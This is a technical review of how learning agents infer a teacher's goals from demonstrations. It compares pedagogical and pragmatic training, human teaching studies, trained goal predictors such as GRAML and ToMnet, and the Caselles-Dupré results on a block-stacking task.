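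Training the teacher and learner to act in ways that reveal their goals makes the teacher's demonstrations clearer. It also makes the learner's policy differ more between goals, so its scores distinguish the goals more clearly when the learner uses it to interpret the teacher.

In this field, "pragmatic" usually describes an observer who assumes that the demonstrator is trying to teach and interprets the demonstration accordingly. *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (Caselles-Dupré, Chetouani and Sigaud, 2022) described an earlier version of the ball task that was closer to this meaning. Most of the balls in the bucket were purple, so a teacher that hardly ever drew one was probably avoiding them, and the pragmatic learner concluded that purple balls achieved nothing. The "pragmatic" learner in the two-phase algorithm does not assume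 that its teacher is trying to teach.

In the ball task, the bonus also discourages ambiguous choices. In the earlier example, an agent with goal 1 drew orange–orange, pink–orange and orange–pink equally often. If a teacher does this and infers its own goal from orange–pink, it will infer goal 2, which has a probability of 3/4, and get no bonus. The other two pairs do earn the bonus, so the teacher learns to draw orange–pink less often when it has goal 1. Orange–pink then becomes better evidence for goal 2, so both goals are easier to recognise.

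The pedagogical teacher that Caselles-Dupré and colleagues trained inferred its own goals correctly 100% of the time, compared with 82% for the naive teacher. For goal 1, it ended up always drawing pink–orange and never orange–orange, which is odd because the two pairs indicate the goal equally clearly once both balls are drawn. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues point out that an orange first ball doesn't yet distinguish the goals. While the policy for goal 2 still makes mistakes, some of that ambiguity may remain after the second ball, which could be enough to shift training towards pink–orange.

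A pragmatic learner with the same habits would be certain that orange–pink means goal 2. This is correct if the teacher is pedagogical but overconfident if the teacher is naive. If a naive teacher drew orange–orange, the pair would have zero probability under both goals, so the learner's posterior would be undefined. The example fits the result on this task, where pragmatism helped when the teacher was pedagogical.

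Rewarding each agent for inferring its goal from its own behaviour has a more basic weakness. Suppose a robot can reach either of two goals by going left or right. The teacher might learn to go left for the first goal and right for the second, while the learner does the reverse. Each would always infer its own goal correctly and the other's incorrectly. The learner would then discard every demonstration that could have corrected it. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues acknowledge that neither agent has a model of the other. Whether mismatched habits are a problem in practice depends on how many equally clear ways a task offers to show a goal, so a more complicated task is a better test.

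### Results with the blocks

The block environment runs in a physics simulator, with one robot arm for the teacher and one for the learner. A goal's list of yes-or-no facts has nine entries, three for closeness and six for stacking. Only 35 of the 512 combinations are physically possible, and these serve as the goals. They include stacks of two or three blocks and pyramids. The robot needs to match only the facts marked true in the goal to earn full reward, so an arrangement with all three blocks together also satisfies "blue near green".

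The pedagogical teacher inferred its own goals correctly 95.6% of the time and the naive teacher 83.4%. In one test, the red and green objects started close together with the blue one further away, and each teacher had to demonstrate "blue near red" and "all three together". The naive teacher moved blue to red for both goals. The pedagogical teacher moved red to blue for the first goal and blue to the other two for the second.

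Caselles-Dupré and colleagues repeated this kind of test in 500 situations and counted a pair of demonstrations as ambiguous if both achieved the same goals. The naive teacher's demonstrations were ambiguous 64% of the time, and the pedagogical teacher's 9%. The researchers chose situations that invite ambiguity, so 64% is not the rate for ordinary demonstrations. The ordinary rate is probably much lower, given the naive teacher's 83.4%.

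They then trained learners with each combination of teacher and learner. The table gives goal inference accuracy (the share of test demonstrations whose goal the learner inferred), goal reaching accuracy (the share of test attempts in which the learner reached the goal it was given), and their product. The product estimates how often a learner would both infer a demonstration's goal and reach it, assuming the two are independent.

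| Demonstrations per goal | Teacher | Learner | Goal inference accuracy | Goal reaching accuracy | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Naive | Literal | 30.9 ± 8.3% | 50.2 ± 2.7% | 0.15 |
| 100 | Naive | Pragmatic | 61.3 ± 2.9% | 84.8 ± 4.1% | 0.52 |
| 100 | Pedagogical | Literal | 49.6 ± 6.6% | 62.7 ± 5.4% | 0.31 |
| 100 | Pedagogical | Pragmatic | 69.2 ± 4.2% | 89.4 ± 2.0% | 0.62 |
| 500 | Naive | Literal | 68.9 ± 1.1% | 90.6 ± 1.4% | 0.62 |
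| 500 | Naive | Pragmatic | 76.3 ± 0.4% | 95.5 ± 0.6% | 0.73 |
| 500 | Pedagogical | Literal | 78.8 ± 0.7% | 91.5 ± 1.1% | 0.72 |
| 500 | Pedagogical | Pragmatic | 82.2 ± 1.2% | 96.8 ± 0.6% | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | Naive | Literal | 75.3 ± 0.9% | 93.3 ± 1.2% | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | Naive | Pragmatic | 76.0 ± 0.9% | 96.6 ± 0.4% | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | Pedagogical | Literal | 80.0 ± 1.6% | 94.5 ± 1.2% | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | Pedagogical | Pragmatic | 84.7 ± 1.8% | 97.1 ± 1.2% | 0.82 |

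With 100 demonstrations per goal and a naive teacher, a pragmatic learner's inference accuracy is 30 points higher than a literal learner's. Replacing the naive teacher with a pedagogical one raises the literal learner's accuracy by 19 points. With 1,000 demonstrations per goal, the pragmatic learner is only slightly more accurate than the literal one when the teacher is naive (76.0% against 75.3%), but a pedagogical teacher still adds about five points with a literal learner and nine with a pragmatic one.

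This pattern makes sense because more data can improve the learner's model of the teacher but can't make an ambiguous demonstration clear. The teacher's policy generated the demonstrations, so on average no observer can infer the goal better than one who uses that policy, provided the score is a proper likelihood. The ceiling is therefore about 83% for observers of the naive teacher and about 96% for observers of the pedagogical one. The best learners came within 7 points of the first ceiling and 11 points of the second.

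It is less clear why the pragmatic learner does so well with few demonstrations. Pragmatic learners were 12.4% better, in relative terms, at inferring their own goals, which supports the intended explanation. But the bonus also gives the learner extra reward for reaching goals, which might speed up learning even if it doesn't improve inference. Comparing the pragmatic learner with one that received the same bonus at random on some of its successes would separate the two effects, but Caselles-Dupré and colleagues don't report this comparison. They found that changing the size of the bonus made no difference.

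With only 10 demonstrations per goal, none of the four pairs mastered all the goals, though the pedagogical teacher with the pragmatic learner still did best. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues attribute the failures to the rule that half of the training data must be demonstrations, which here means replaying at most a few hundred recordings over and over.

Demonstrations roughly halved the time a pragmatic learner needed to reach 90% of its goals, compared with practising alone. In simulation this doesn't save time overall, because the teacher had to learn everything first. It would save time if the teacher already had the skill, as a person might.

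### Acting well without inferring well

How the learner trains on demonstrations matters at least as much as pedagogy and pragmatism. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues compared their method with three alternatives, all using a pedagogical teacher and a pragmatic learner.

| Training scheme | Goal inference accuracy | Goal reaching accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only, own attempts discarded | 5.3% | 6.2% |
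| Two-phase method plus behavioural cloning | 2.3% | 52.5% |
| Original imitation method: reward 1 for demonstrations, 0 for own attempts | 59.1% | 73.8% |
| Two-phase method: reward 4 for demonstrations, normal reward for own attempts | 69.2% | 89.4% |

The loop explains why the first scheme failed. A learner that starts by guessing keeps few demonstrations, and in this scheme it has nothing else to learn from.

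With behavioural cloning, inference accuracy fell to 2.3%, slightly below the 2.9% expected from guessing, even though the learner could still reach more than half of the goals. This result is more surprising, because cloning trains the policy directly to output the actions in the demonstrations, which ought to make the learner more like its teacher and so better at inferring the teacher's goals.

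Caselles-Dupré and colleagues explain that the cloning updates interfere with inference by changing the action probabilities. They don't say how, but cloning may fit the typical action and ignore how much actions vary around it, whereas the likelihood depends on both. A policy could then choose good actions and still be useless for scoring someone else's actions. The loop would make this worse, since a learner that infers the wrong goal from nearly every demonstration has almost nothing to clone. So the result doesn't show that cloning would fail if the learner knew the goals.

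### How people show what they are doing

Pedagogical teachers are modelled on people. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, a paper first presented at a conference in 2016, compared people who were carrying out a task with people who were demonstrating it. In their model, the demonstrator considers what an observer would infer from each possible trajectory j if the observer thought the demonstrator was simply doing the task. It then favours the trajectories that would lead the observer to the true reward R:

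P_show(j|R) ∝ P_observe(R|j)^α

A higher α makes the demonstrator prefer the clearest trajectories more strongly. In the ball task, an observer would give goal 1 a probability of 1 after orange–orange or pink–orange and 1/4 after orange–pink. With α = 1, a demonstrator with goal 1 therefore draws orange–pink one time in nine, down from one in three. With α = 5, it does so about once in 2,000 draws. An observer who knows that the demonstrator has α = 1 also infers more from orange–pink, giving goal 2 a probability of 9/10 instead of 3/4.

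Ho and colleagues tested the model in two online experiments with 60 participants each. The first used a small grid with three possible goals. Some participants earned a bonus for reaching the goal, and others for how well a partner did after watching them. Two of the goals had both a route that clearly pointed to the goal and one that at first seemed to lead somewhere else. Out of three rounds for each of these goals, participants whose bonus depended on a partner took the clearer route 1.82 times on average, compared with 1.05 times for those rewarded for reaching the goal.

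People who were showing also swerved more on the way to the third goal, which the model didn't predict. A NIPS reviewer of the draft of *Showing versus doing* (2016) asked whether the clearer routes were useful to an observer. The question is fair, since every route ended at the goal and so revealed it.

The second experiment avoids this problem because reaching the goal reveals little about the rest of the reward. The goal was worth 10 points. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), giving eight possible reward functions. Participants knew which colours were safe. Those in the showing group were told that another person would watch them and then play on a different grid, and that this person's points would be added to their own bonus.

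They visited a greater variety of safe colours than the other group, spent more of their time on coloured tiles (87% of visits after the first, against 82%), and returned far more often to tiles they had already crossed (1.38 times on average, against 0.10). They still earned just as many points, because the task did not penalise extra steps.

A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes that the demonstrator is just doing the task, recovered the rewards more accurately from the showing group. This matches the block results, where a pedagogical teacher helped even a literal learner. Ho and colleagues also checked that showing wasn't merely more random behaviour. Their model of showing fitted the showing group better than a model of ordinary planning did, even with no limit on the planning model's noise.

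However, not everyone who is told to teach does so. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, reanalysed the data from the second experiment and found that the model of showing was the better fit for only 70% of the people in the showing group.

The observer's expectations also affect learning. In *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, Ho, Littman and colleagues showed new participants recordings of doing and showing, and told them either that the demonstrator meant to communicate or that the demonstrator did not. People learned more when the demonstrator was showing, and also when they believed the demonstrator was showing. In *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020), the demonstrator has two kinds of goal, one about the world and one about the observer's beliefs. The pedagogical block-stacker has a similar pair of rewards, but the only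 observer it models is itself.

### Adapting to the other agent

A few months after the block study, the same researchers tried a learner that adapts to its teacher. *Overcoming Referential Ambiguity in Language-Guided Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) replaces the teacher's demonstration with an instruction. The blocks are plain red, plain blue and striped blue, and the teacher can mention only one feature of each, so "put blue next to red" could mean either blue block. The learner rephrases the goal it has inferred, and the teacher says whether the rephrasing matches. After a mismatch, a pragmatic learner becomes less likely to use that phrase for that goal.

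With a pedagogical teacher, the pragmatic learner eventually stopped making mistakes, while a literal learner kept making them at a steady rate. Unlike the literal learner, the pragmatic learner could also learn whether a teacher preferred to mention colour or texture. Because the pragmatic learner corrects itself against the teacher's answers, it should avoid the left–right mismatch described earlier, although the task had only three goals.

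Roboticists call behaviour legible when it makes the agent's goal easy to recognise. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams of agents to act legibly for each other. Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025), in *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, made only the leader of a pair legible. The leader knew which item the pair should go for next, and the follower had to infer it by Bayes' rule. For each action, a legible leader received a reward equal to the probability of the true goal given that action.

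In a foraging task, both agents had to be present to pick up each item of food. With a legible leader, the follower identified the next item half a step to one step sooner on small grids and about 8 to 17 steps sooner on large ones. The team also finished in significantly fewer steps on five of the seven grid sizes.

The results were weaker when the agents had to hunt prey that ran away. On a 10×10 grid the legible team caught all seven prey in about 90 steps, compared with 113 for the ordinary team, but on larger grids it had no advantage. Faria and colleagues suggest that a leader who puts clear signals ahead of efficient pursuit gives the prey time to group together. The leader was rewarded for legibility, whereas the pedagogical block-stacker keeps its full task reward and earns a bonus only when it succeeds. The block-stacker's design seems safer when signalling clearly interferes with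 the task.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, work out how much a literal observer can lose. Suppose the true goal has k equally good actions and a rival goal has m, where m is at least k and the rival's actions include all of the true goal's. Even if the demonstrator never makes a mistake, the observer's probability for the true goal after one action can't exceed:

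m·b / (m·b + k·b′)

Here b and b′ are the prior probabilities of the true goal and its rival. If each pair of balls is treated as a single action, then k = 1, m = 3 and equal priors give the familiar 3/4 for orange–pink.

In one example, a simulated person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes, with two blocks left. The first shape needs both at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. The person's goal is the first shape, so the person puts a block at the side. If the robot started with a probability below one third for that shape, it still assigns the second a higher probability and puts the last block on top. The person has no way to get the right shape, because putting a block on top would also have been wrong.

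A robot that expects the person to choose informative actions does better. It infers that someone who wanted the second shape would have started with the block on top, so a person who starts with a block at the side must want the first shape. As the person approaches perfect rationality, the robot's probability for the first shape approaches 1, whatever its prior.

This solution requires every goal to have its own action that the person can choose without any loss. It also depends on the person following the convention. When the robot initially strongly favours the wrong shape, the person's incentive to choose the informative action can be tiny, and someone who is only roughly rational may not act on it.

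## Training a separate neural network to predict the goal

A learner can train a goal predictor on examples instead of scoring goals with its own policy. The predictor is usually a recurrent network, which reads the demonstration one state and action at a time and updates its hidden state, a list of numbers, at each step. Common types are the GRU and the slightly more complex LSTM, which Caselles-Dupré and colleagues compared with own-policy inference. After the last step, an output layer turns the hidden state into one score per goal. A softmax then takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives a probability q(g|d) for every goal.

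For each training demonstration d, the cross-entropy loss is −log q(g|d), where q(g|d) is the probability the network assigns to the teacher's actual goal g. The loss is 0 if that probability is 1, about 0.7 if it is one half, and about 4.6 if it is 1%. An optimiser adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss. If the network will have to predict goals from unfinished demonstrations, the training set should include some that stop early.

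### Why the ideal output is the posterior

Each label names a single goal, so cross-entropy might seem to teach the network to be certain. It doesn't if the same behaviour occurs with different labels. In the ball task, with equally common goals and the policies assumed earlier, three-quarters of the orange–pink demonstrations come from a teacher with goal 2. If the network gives goal 2 a probability of x after this draw, its average loss is:

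−¾ log x − ¼ log(1 − x)

This is lowest at x = ¾, where it equals 0.56. It is 0.69 at x = ½ and 1.16 at x = 0.99, so a near-certain prediction is penalized more here than a 50/50 prediction.

The same holds for any set of goals. Averaged over all demonstrations, the loss is:

E_d[ H(P(·|d)) + KL(P(·|d) ‖ q(·|d)) ]

H is the entropy of the true posterior, the uncertainty that remains even with a perfect network. KL is the divergence between the true posterior and the network's output, and it is zero only when the two are equal. Training can reduce only the KL term, so the best possible network outputs P(g|d). Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* for networks that predict missing values in a dataset, and Wantlin and colleagues derive the same loss for goals. To reach this optimum, the network must be flexible enough to represent the posterior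 and have enough training examples to approximate the full distribution.

Networks can come close to this ideal. Müller and colleagues trained one on random smooth functions drawn from a Gaussian process, for which the exact answer is known. Its predictions and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. In *Universal priors* (2026), a pretrained transformer also came very close to the true Bayesian estimate under its training distribution. Both studies used statistical problems for which the experimenters could generate as much data as they liked, which is rarely possible with a human teacher.

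### Whose behaviour the network learns

The P in this derivation is the distribution of the training examples. The frequency of each goal in the data is the prior, and the behaviour recorded for each goal gives the likelihood. Together they determine the posterior that the network is trained to approximate. Replacing an LSTM with a transformer can change how close the approximation is, but not the posterior itself.

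The prior is easy to change after training. The learner multiplies each output by the goal's new prior, divides by the goal's frequency in the training data, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If goal 2 made up half of the training examples but only 10% of teachers now have it, the 3/4 for orange–pink becomes 1/4, as Bayes' rule requires. The learner can't correct the likelihood this way, because it would need to know how the new teacher behaves.

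If the examples are the teacher's own demonstrations, the network learns how that teacher acts, including habits that the learner doesn't share. A teacher who always circles the table before building a pyramid gives the goal away to a network that has seen this often enough, even if circling makes no sense to the learner. But someone has to state the goal of every training example. (The same data can also support a method closer to own-policy inference: *GRAIL* (2026) trains a policy to imitate the teacher for each goal and scores new behaviour with those.)

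The learner can also generate its own training examples. It picks a goal, runs its policy for that goal, and stores the recording with the goal as its label. The likelihood in the training data then comes from the learner's own policy, so an ideal predictor would output the same posterior as own-policy inference. This method needs no labels from the teacher, but it again assumes that the teacher acts like the learner.

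The label must be the goal the learner was pursuing. Hindsight relabelling would be a mistake here, because a network trained on achieved goals learns to predict what a trajectory accomplished instead of what the learner was trying to achieve.

Contrastive IRL, the method of Wantlin and colleagues, trains its predictor on the learner's own attempts to reach goals. During pretraining, the learner sees no demonstrations and receives no external rewards. It repeatedly picks the least typical state it has visited as a goal, tries to reach it, and trains the predictor on the result. The derivation assumes a fully trained policy, so early attempts give the predictor a poor model of a competent teacher. The rule for choosing goals also sets the prior, which may give unusual states more weight than teachers do.

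This predictor scores each state-action pair separately and multiplies the results, as own-policy inference does. If the teacher's actions depend only on the current state and the goal, treating the steps separately loses nothing. In every environment that Wantlin and colleagues tested, this version did better than a network that took the whole trajectory as input. It has fewer parameters to train, which probably helped. However, it can't represent habits that depend on what the teacher did earlier.

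### Paying for inference in advance

Training a network in advance to output the posterior directly is called amortised inference, because the large computation needed for training is spread over many later uses. Own-policy inference processes the demonstration once for every goal, while a recurrent predictor processes it once in total. Extra goals only make the predictor's output layer larger.

Amortisation can make inference much faster. On one Gaussian-process problem, the network of Müller and colleagues was more than 200 times faster at test time than one standard method and 1,000 to 8,000 times faster than another. Both of those methods are slow and iterative, though. Own-policy inference already takes little compute when the list of goals is short, since the policy already exists and a computer can score the goals in parallel. Amortisation matters more if scoring a goal requires planning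 or simulation.

An amortised network also gives the same answer however much time is available, so more computation can't correct its mistakes. A learner with an explicit likelihood can spend extra computation on a difficult demonstration, for example by simulating more possible paths. A predictor trained on the learner's own attempts also goes out of date whenever the policy changes. In the two-phase algorithm described earlier, this happens in every cycle, so the predictor would need constant retraining. Own-policy inference avoids this because it always uses the latest policy.

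### New goals and GRAML

A softmax with 35 outputs can't recognise a 36th goal. Adding an output means collecting examples of the new goal and training again.

One way around this is to predict each part of a goal separately. In the block environment, a network could output a probability for each of the nine facts about closeness and stacking, which would let it describe a combination it had never seen. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses outputs of this kind in the cooking game Overcooked, with one probability for each predefined intention, such as picking up an onion. But separate probabilities don't show which parts belong to the same goal. If "blue near green" and "blue near red" each get 50%, the goal might include exactly one of them, or it might include both or neither.

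Shamir and Mirsky (2025), in *GRAML*, take another approach and train a network to judge whether two trajectories have the same goal. It consists of two LSTMs with identical weights, an arrangement known as a Siamese network. Each LSTM reads one trajectory and turns it into a vector, called an embedding. The similarity of the trajectories is:

similarity(v¹, v²) = exp(−Σ |v¹ᵢ − v²ᵢ|)

The sum adds the differences between corresponding numbers in the two embeddings. Identical embeddings have a similarity of 1, and embeddings with a total distance of 3 have a similarity of 0.05. For training, agents pursue a set of base goals, and the system pairs their trajectories, labelling a pair 1 if the goals match and 0 if they don't. Minimizing cross-entropy on these labels moves the embeddings of trajectories with the same goal closer together and moves the others farther apart. The system also deletes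 random parts of the trajectories so that the network learns to handle gaps.

To add a goal, GRAML needs just one example trajectory that reaches it. It compares the embedding of a new trajectory with that of each goal's example and picks the goal whose example is most similar. If a goal has several examples, GRAML averages their similarities to the new trajectory.

GRAML has two versions. BG-GRAML trains a separate agent for each base goal and gets its example of a new goal from an expert or a planning algorithm. GC-GRAML trains one goal-conditioned policy and uses it to generate the example. Shamir and Mirsky compared GC-GRAML with GC-DRACO, a version of DRACO that scores trajectories with a single goal-conditioned policy. The two tasks were parking a car and reaching for a point with a robot arm. The table shows the percentage of goals each method recognised.

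| Part of the trajectory observed | Parking: GC-GRAML | Parking: GC-DRACO | Reaching: GC-GRAML | Reaching: GC-DRACO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 30% | 43 | 42 | 45 | 35 |
| First 50% | 45 | 49 | 74 | 56 |
| First 70% | 76 | 54 | 82 | 79 |
| Random 30% | 84 | 55 | 83 | 82 |
| Random 50% | 88 | 56 | 91 | 90 |
| Random 70% | 88 | 66 | 92 | 94 |
| All | 89 | 71 | 92 | 95 |

GC-GRAML has a large advantage in parking when it sees most of the trajectory or a random sample of it. On the arm, it is clearly ahead only when it sees the first half or less. Most standard deviations are between 10 and 25 points, so the small differences mean little. The observed agents had learned with a different algorithm from the one used to train the recogniser's policy. A network trained to ignore variation between trajectories may handle this mismatch better than a score that penalises every unexpected action,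 though Shamir and Mirsky don't test this explanation.

The running times are harder to interpret. GC-GRAML took 36 seconds to prepare for a new set of goals in parking and 87 seconds with the arm, while GC-DRACO exceeded the two-hour limit in both. But Shamir and Mirsky state that GC-DRACO learns its policy once, before any goals arrive. A goal-conditioned policy that can already pursue the new goals needs no preparation, so the two hours probably include training that GC-GRAML did before the goals arrived. Recognition then took GC-GRAML 2.2 seconds and GC-DRACO 2.5 seconds in parking, and 5.3 and 2.2 seconds respectively with the arm.

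BG-GRAML takes less time to prepare than methods that train a separate policy for each goal. Ordinary DRACO took ten hours to prepare for five parking goals, while BG-GRAML needs no preparation time if an expert supplies the examples. In the maze and grid tasks, BG-GRAML's accuracy was never more than 8 points below that of methods trained on the same goals they had to recognise.

GRAML's similarities aren't a posterior, however. Suppose an ambiguous trajectory has a similarity of 0.5 to both an example of goal A and an example of goal B. Because distances obey the triangle inequality, the two examples must have a similarity of at least 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to each other, even if they obviously show different goals. The network therefore has to assign too low a similarity between the ambiguous trajectory and at least one example, or too high a similarity between the two examples. It can still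 rank the goals correctly. If a goal has only one example, that example also needs to be clear. Carrying the blue block over to the pair, for instance, would be a poor reference for either goal.

Shamir and Mirsky found that GRAML's accuracy rose with the number of base goals, and they warn that it may fail on goals in areas its training trajectories never visited.

### Machine Theory of Mind

Training networks to understand other agents became a research programme with ToMnet, which Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018). They wanted to avoid both hand-written models of rational agents and the slow algorithms that invert those models. ToMnet has three parts. A character net summarises an agent's past episodes, a mental state net summarises the current episode so far, and a prediction net uses both summaries to predict what the agent will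 do next. The training targets are observable events, such as the agent's next move or the object it ends up taking, so nobody has to label goals.

Their first experiment tested the network against exact Bayesian inference. The agents moved at random on a grid, and each had its own fixed probabilities for five actions. In one "species" (α = 0.01), almost every agent strongly preferred a single action. In another (α = 3), agents spread their choices more evenly. Here α is the parameter of the Dirichlet distribution that generated the agents. If an agent has taken an action c times in n observations, the exact probability that it will take it next is:

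(c + α) / (n + 5α)

After seeing an agent move left once, an ideal observer therefore expects it to move left again with probability 96% in the first species and 25% in the second. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a separate ToMnet for each species, using 1,000 agents, and its predictions approximated the ideal observer's. Each network predicted its own species better than others, as a Bayesian with that species' prior would. A network trained on a mixture of species learned to infer which one an agent belonged to.

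In the next experiment, agents planned optimal routes to one of four objects in a maze. Given one episode of an agent's behavior, ToMnet predicted which object the same agent would take in a new maze. In one version, a fifth of the agents were heavily penalized for walking and usually took the closest object. ToMnet learned to account for this, predicting the same choice more confidently after a long detour to an object than after a short walk to the nearest one.

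It also revealed habits its designers didn't know about. Among agents trained by reinforcement learning with limited vision and no memory, it separated those that followed walls on the right from those that followed walls on the left. A learner relying on its own policy couldn't represent this difference unless it behaved in both ways itself.

Later systems extended the idea. *ToMCAT* (2025) adapts ToMnet to teams, using one model to predict several types of agent from different observers' viewpoints. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), Doering, Malladi and colleagues added explicit outputs for an agent's preferences and its beliefs about which places are open, and fed these into the goal prediction. An experimenter can then edit a belief and see how the predicted destination changes. The team trained the network on 2,040 simulated walks to one of 24 destinations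 and compared it with an inverse planner that had a nearly correct model of how the walkers moved.

Halfway through a walk, the network identified 36.3% of destinations and the planner 34.8%. With the complete walk, including the arrival, the planner identified 93.1% and the network 55.6%. Doering and colleagues explain that their network averages over all the steps, which dilutes the final one. A network's architecture can therefore keep its predictions far from the ideal answer, even though it doesn't change what that answer is.

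### Where trained predictors fail

The guarantee about the posterior covers only demonstrations like those in the training data. Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021) tested other kinds in *AGENT*, using animations modelled on experiments with infants. An observer watches an agent's typical behaviour, then must rate a surprising video as more surprising than an expected one, so guessing would score 50%. *AGENT* compared ToMnet-G, an extended ToMnet, with a Bayesian inverse planner that had a built-in physics simulator.

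| Test | ToMnet-G | Inverse planner |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of trial seen in training | 90% | 96% |
| One kind of trial left out of training | 65% | 94% |
| One whole scenario left out of training | 71% | 94% |

In one kind of trial, the surprising video shows an agent passing through a wall. When training left out this kind of trial, ToMnet-G ranked the pair correctly only 5% of the time. The trials it had trained on rewarded expecting the more direct path, so it probably learned to expect that path without learning that walls are solid. The planner did better, but it needed an accurate reconstruction of the scene and a model of the physics. The result is also from 2021, and Shu and colleagues suggest that training on a wider range of situations might help.

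The 90% score partly reflects a shortcut. In some preference trials, the less desired object was always behind the harder obstacle, so a network could predict the agent's choice from the obstacles and ignore what the agent had preferred before. ToMnet-G scored 100% on both kinds of trial with this cue, but 57% and 67% on the two kinds without it. Cross-entropy and similar losses don't discourage a network from using such a cue, because the cue predicts the answer in the training data, and a test set with the same cue won't reveal the problem.

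Calibration is the other common weakness. *WoRD* (Anschel and Keren, 2026) compares a GRU goal predictor with its own method, which learns to generate paths towards each candidate goal and then applies Bayes' rule. In a simulation where paths to different goals soon diverge, the predictor's first choice was right more often (88.4% against 84.6%). At real roundabouts, where vehicles follow the same arc until they exit, WoRD's was right more often (71.3% against 63.4%). The predictor's Brier score, a squared error for probabilities where lower is better, was about equal to WoRD's in the simulation (0.12 against 0.13) but worse at the roundabouts (0.32 against 0.22). The test roundabouts were new to both methods, so the ambiguity of the shared arc may not explain the whole gap.

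Anschel and Keren emphasize how often each method assigned a probability of at least 92% to a wrong goal, which they report as 48.4% of moments for the predictor at roundabouts and 14.1% for WoRD. The first figure doesn't fit their other results, because a predictor whose first choice is right 63.4% of the time can be confidently wrong at most 36.6% of the time, unless the two measures average over different cases. The Brier scores are safer evidence, and WoRD's are still better when the path is ambiguous.

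They attribute the overconfidence to cross-entropy, which they describe as pushing all the probability onto the labelled goal. The ball example shows that this is not true with unlimited data. It can happen with limited data, because recorded paths consist of real numbers and hardly ever repeat exactly, so a large network can memorise the label of each path and never learn that similar paths led to other goals.

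A learner that trains on its own attempts can avoid memorisation by continually generating new ones. With a fixed set of teacher demonstrations, the usual precautions are to stop training when the loss on held-out examples starts to rise, or to fit a temperature to those examples. When these precautions work, the predictor has an advantage over own-policy inference on long demonstrations, because its loss penalises overconfidence about the whole demonstration. It can therefore learn to discount a hundred steps that repeat the same weak evidence.

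## Which method does better with few and with many demonstrations

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues compared own-policy inference with a goal predictor, an LSTM with 512 hidden units, in the block environment. They trained the predictor for 300 passes through a set of the teacher's demonstrations, each labelled with its goal, and tested it on 500 new demonstrations. It predicts the goal with the highest probability.

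The table shows the percentage of test demonstrations whose goal each method correctly inferred. The paper's own comparison covers the predictor and the pragmatic learner. The last column adds the literal learner from the paper's main experiment.

| Teacher | Demonstrations per goal | Goal predictor | Own policy, pragmatic learner | Own policy, literal learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogical | 100 | 46.2 | 69.2 | 49.6 |
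| Pedagogical | 500 | 70.0 | 82.2 | 78.8 |
| Pedagogical | 1,000 | 82.0 | 84.7 | 80.0 |
| Naive | 100 | 38.4 | 61.3 | 30.9 |
| Naive | 500 | 67.1 | 76.3 | 68.9 |
| Naive | 1,000 | 68.2 | 76.0 | 75.3 |

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues conclude that own-policy inference does better than the trained predictor in every case, especially with few demonstrations, when the predictor has too few examples to learn from. With 100 demonstrations per goal, the pragmatic learner leads by 23 points with both the naive and the pedagogical teacher. With 1,000, it leads by 8 points with the naive teacher and 3 with the pedagogical one.

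A 23-point lead is too large to be due to chance, but a 3-point lead could be. On 500 test demonstrations, a score near 80% has a standard error of almost 2 points. Retraining the LSTM from a different random start would add more variation, but it's hard to say how much because the predictor's scores have no error bars. The scores also improve unevenly. Going from 500 to 1,000 demonstrations per goal adds 12 points with the pedagogical teacher but only 1 with the naive teacher, although the score with the naive teacher is still far below its ceiling of about 83%.

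### The early lead depends on the pragmatic bonus

The literal learner also infers goals with its own policy, but it gets no bonus for recognising its own goals. With 100 demonstrations per goal, it is 3 points ahead of the predictor when the teacher is pedagogical and 7 to 8 points behind when the teacher is naive. Both differences are smaller than the standard deviation of the literal learner's results (6.6 and 8.3 points), so the two methods are roughly tied. The literal learner leads most clearly with more data, by 9 points with 500 pedagogical demonstrations per goal and by 7 points with 1,000 naive ones, but it is 2 points behind with 1,000 pedagogical demonstrations.

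Without the bonus, own-policy inference has no clear advantage when there are the fewest demonstrations. It's still reasonable to count the bonus in its favour, since it requires nothing more from the teacher. But the bonus changes how the learner trains, and the inference is the same with or without it.

The difference is probably due to skill. With 100 naive demonstrations per goal, the literal learner reaches the goal it is given 50% of the time and the pragmatic learner 85%. A learner that can't build a pyramid has a poor model of how someone else would build one. But skill isn't sufficient. The learner trained with behavioural cloning, described earlier, reached about half of its goals and inferred the teacher's goals no better than chance.

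### What each method had to learn from

"Few" demonstrations means 100 for each of 35 goals, or 3,500 in all. At ten seconds each, a person would need almost ten hours to record them, and almost a hundred hours to record the largest set. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues also trained learners with 10 demonstrations per goal but report no predictor score for that setting, so the comparison doesn't cover a robot that sees someone do a task once or twice.

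The learner also has much more experience than the predictor. It practises for 24 million steps, about 70 times as many as 3,500 demonstrations contain, and is always given the goal it is attempting. The predictor gets no practice data.

The predictor has better labels because it gets the goal of every training demonstration, while the learner can use only the demonstrations whose goals it guesses correctly.

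The policy applies the same small networks to every block and pair of blocks, so some of what it learns about putting red on green should carry over to blue on green. The LSTM has no such structure and may have to learn each colour combination separately. Its recurrent connections alone contain over a million weights, which is a lot to fit to 3,500 examples, and the description of its training includes no precautions against memorising them. An easy improvement would be to swap the colours in each recording and its label, which would turn every demonstration into six.

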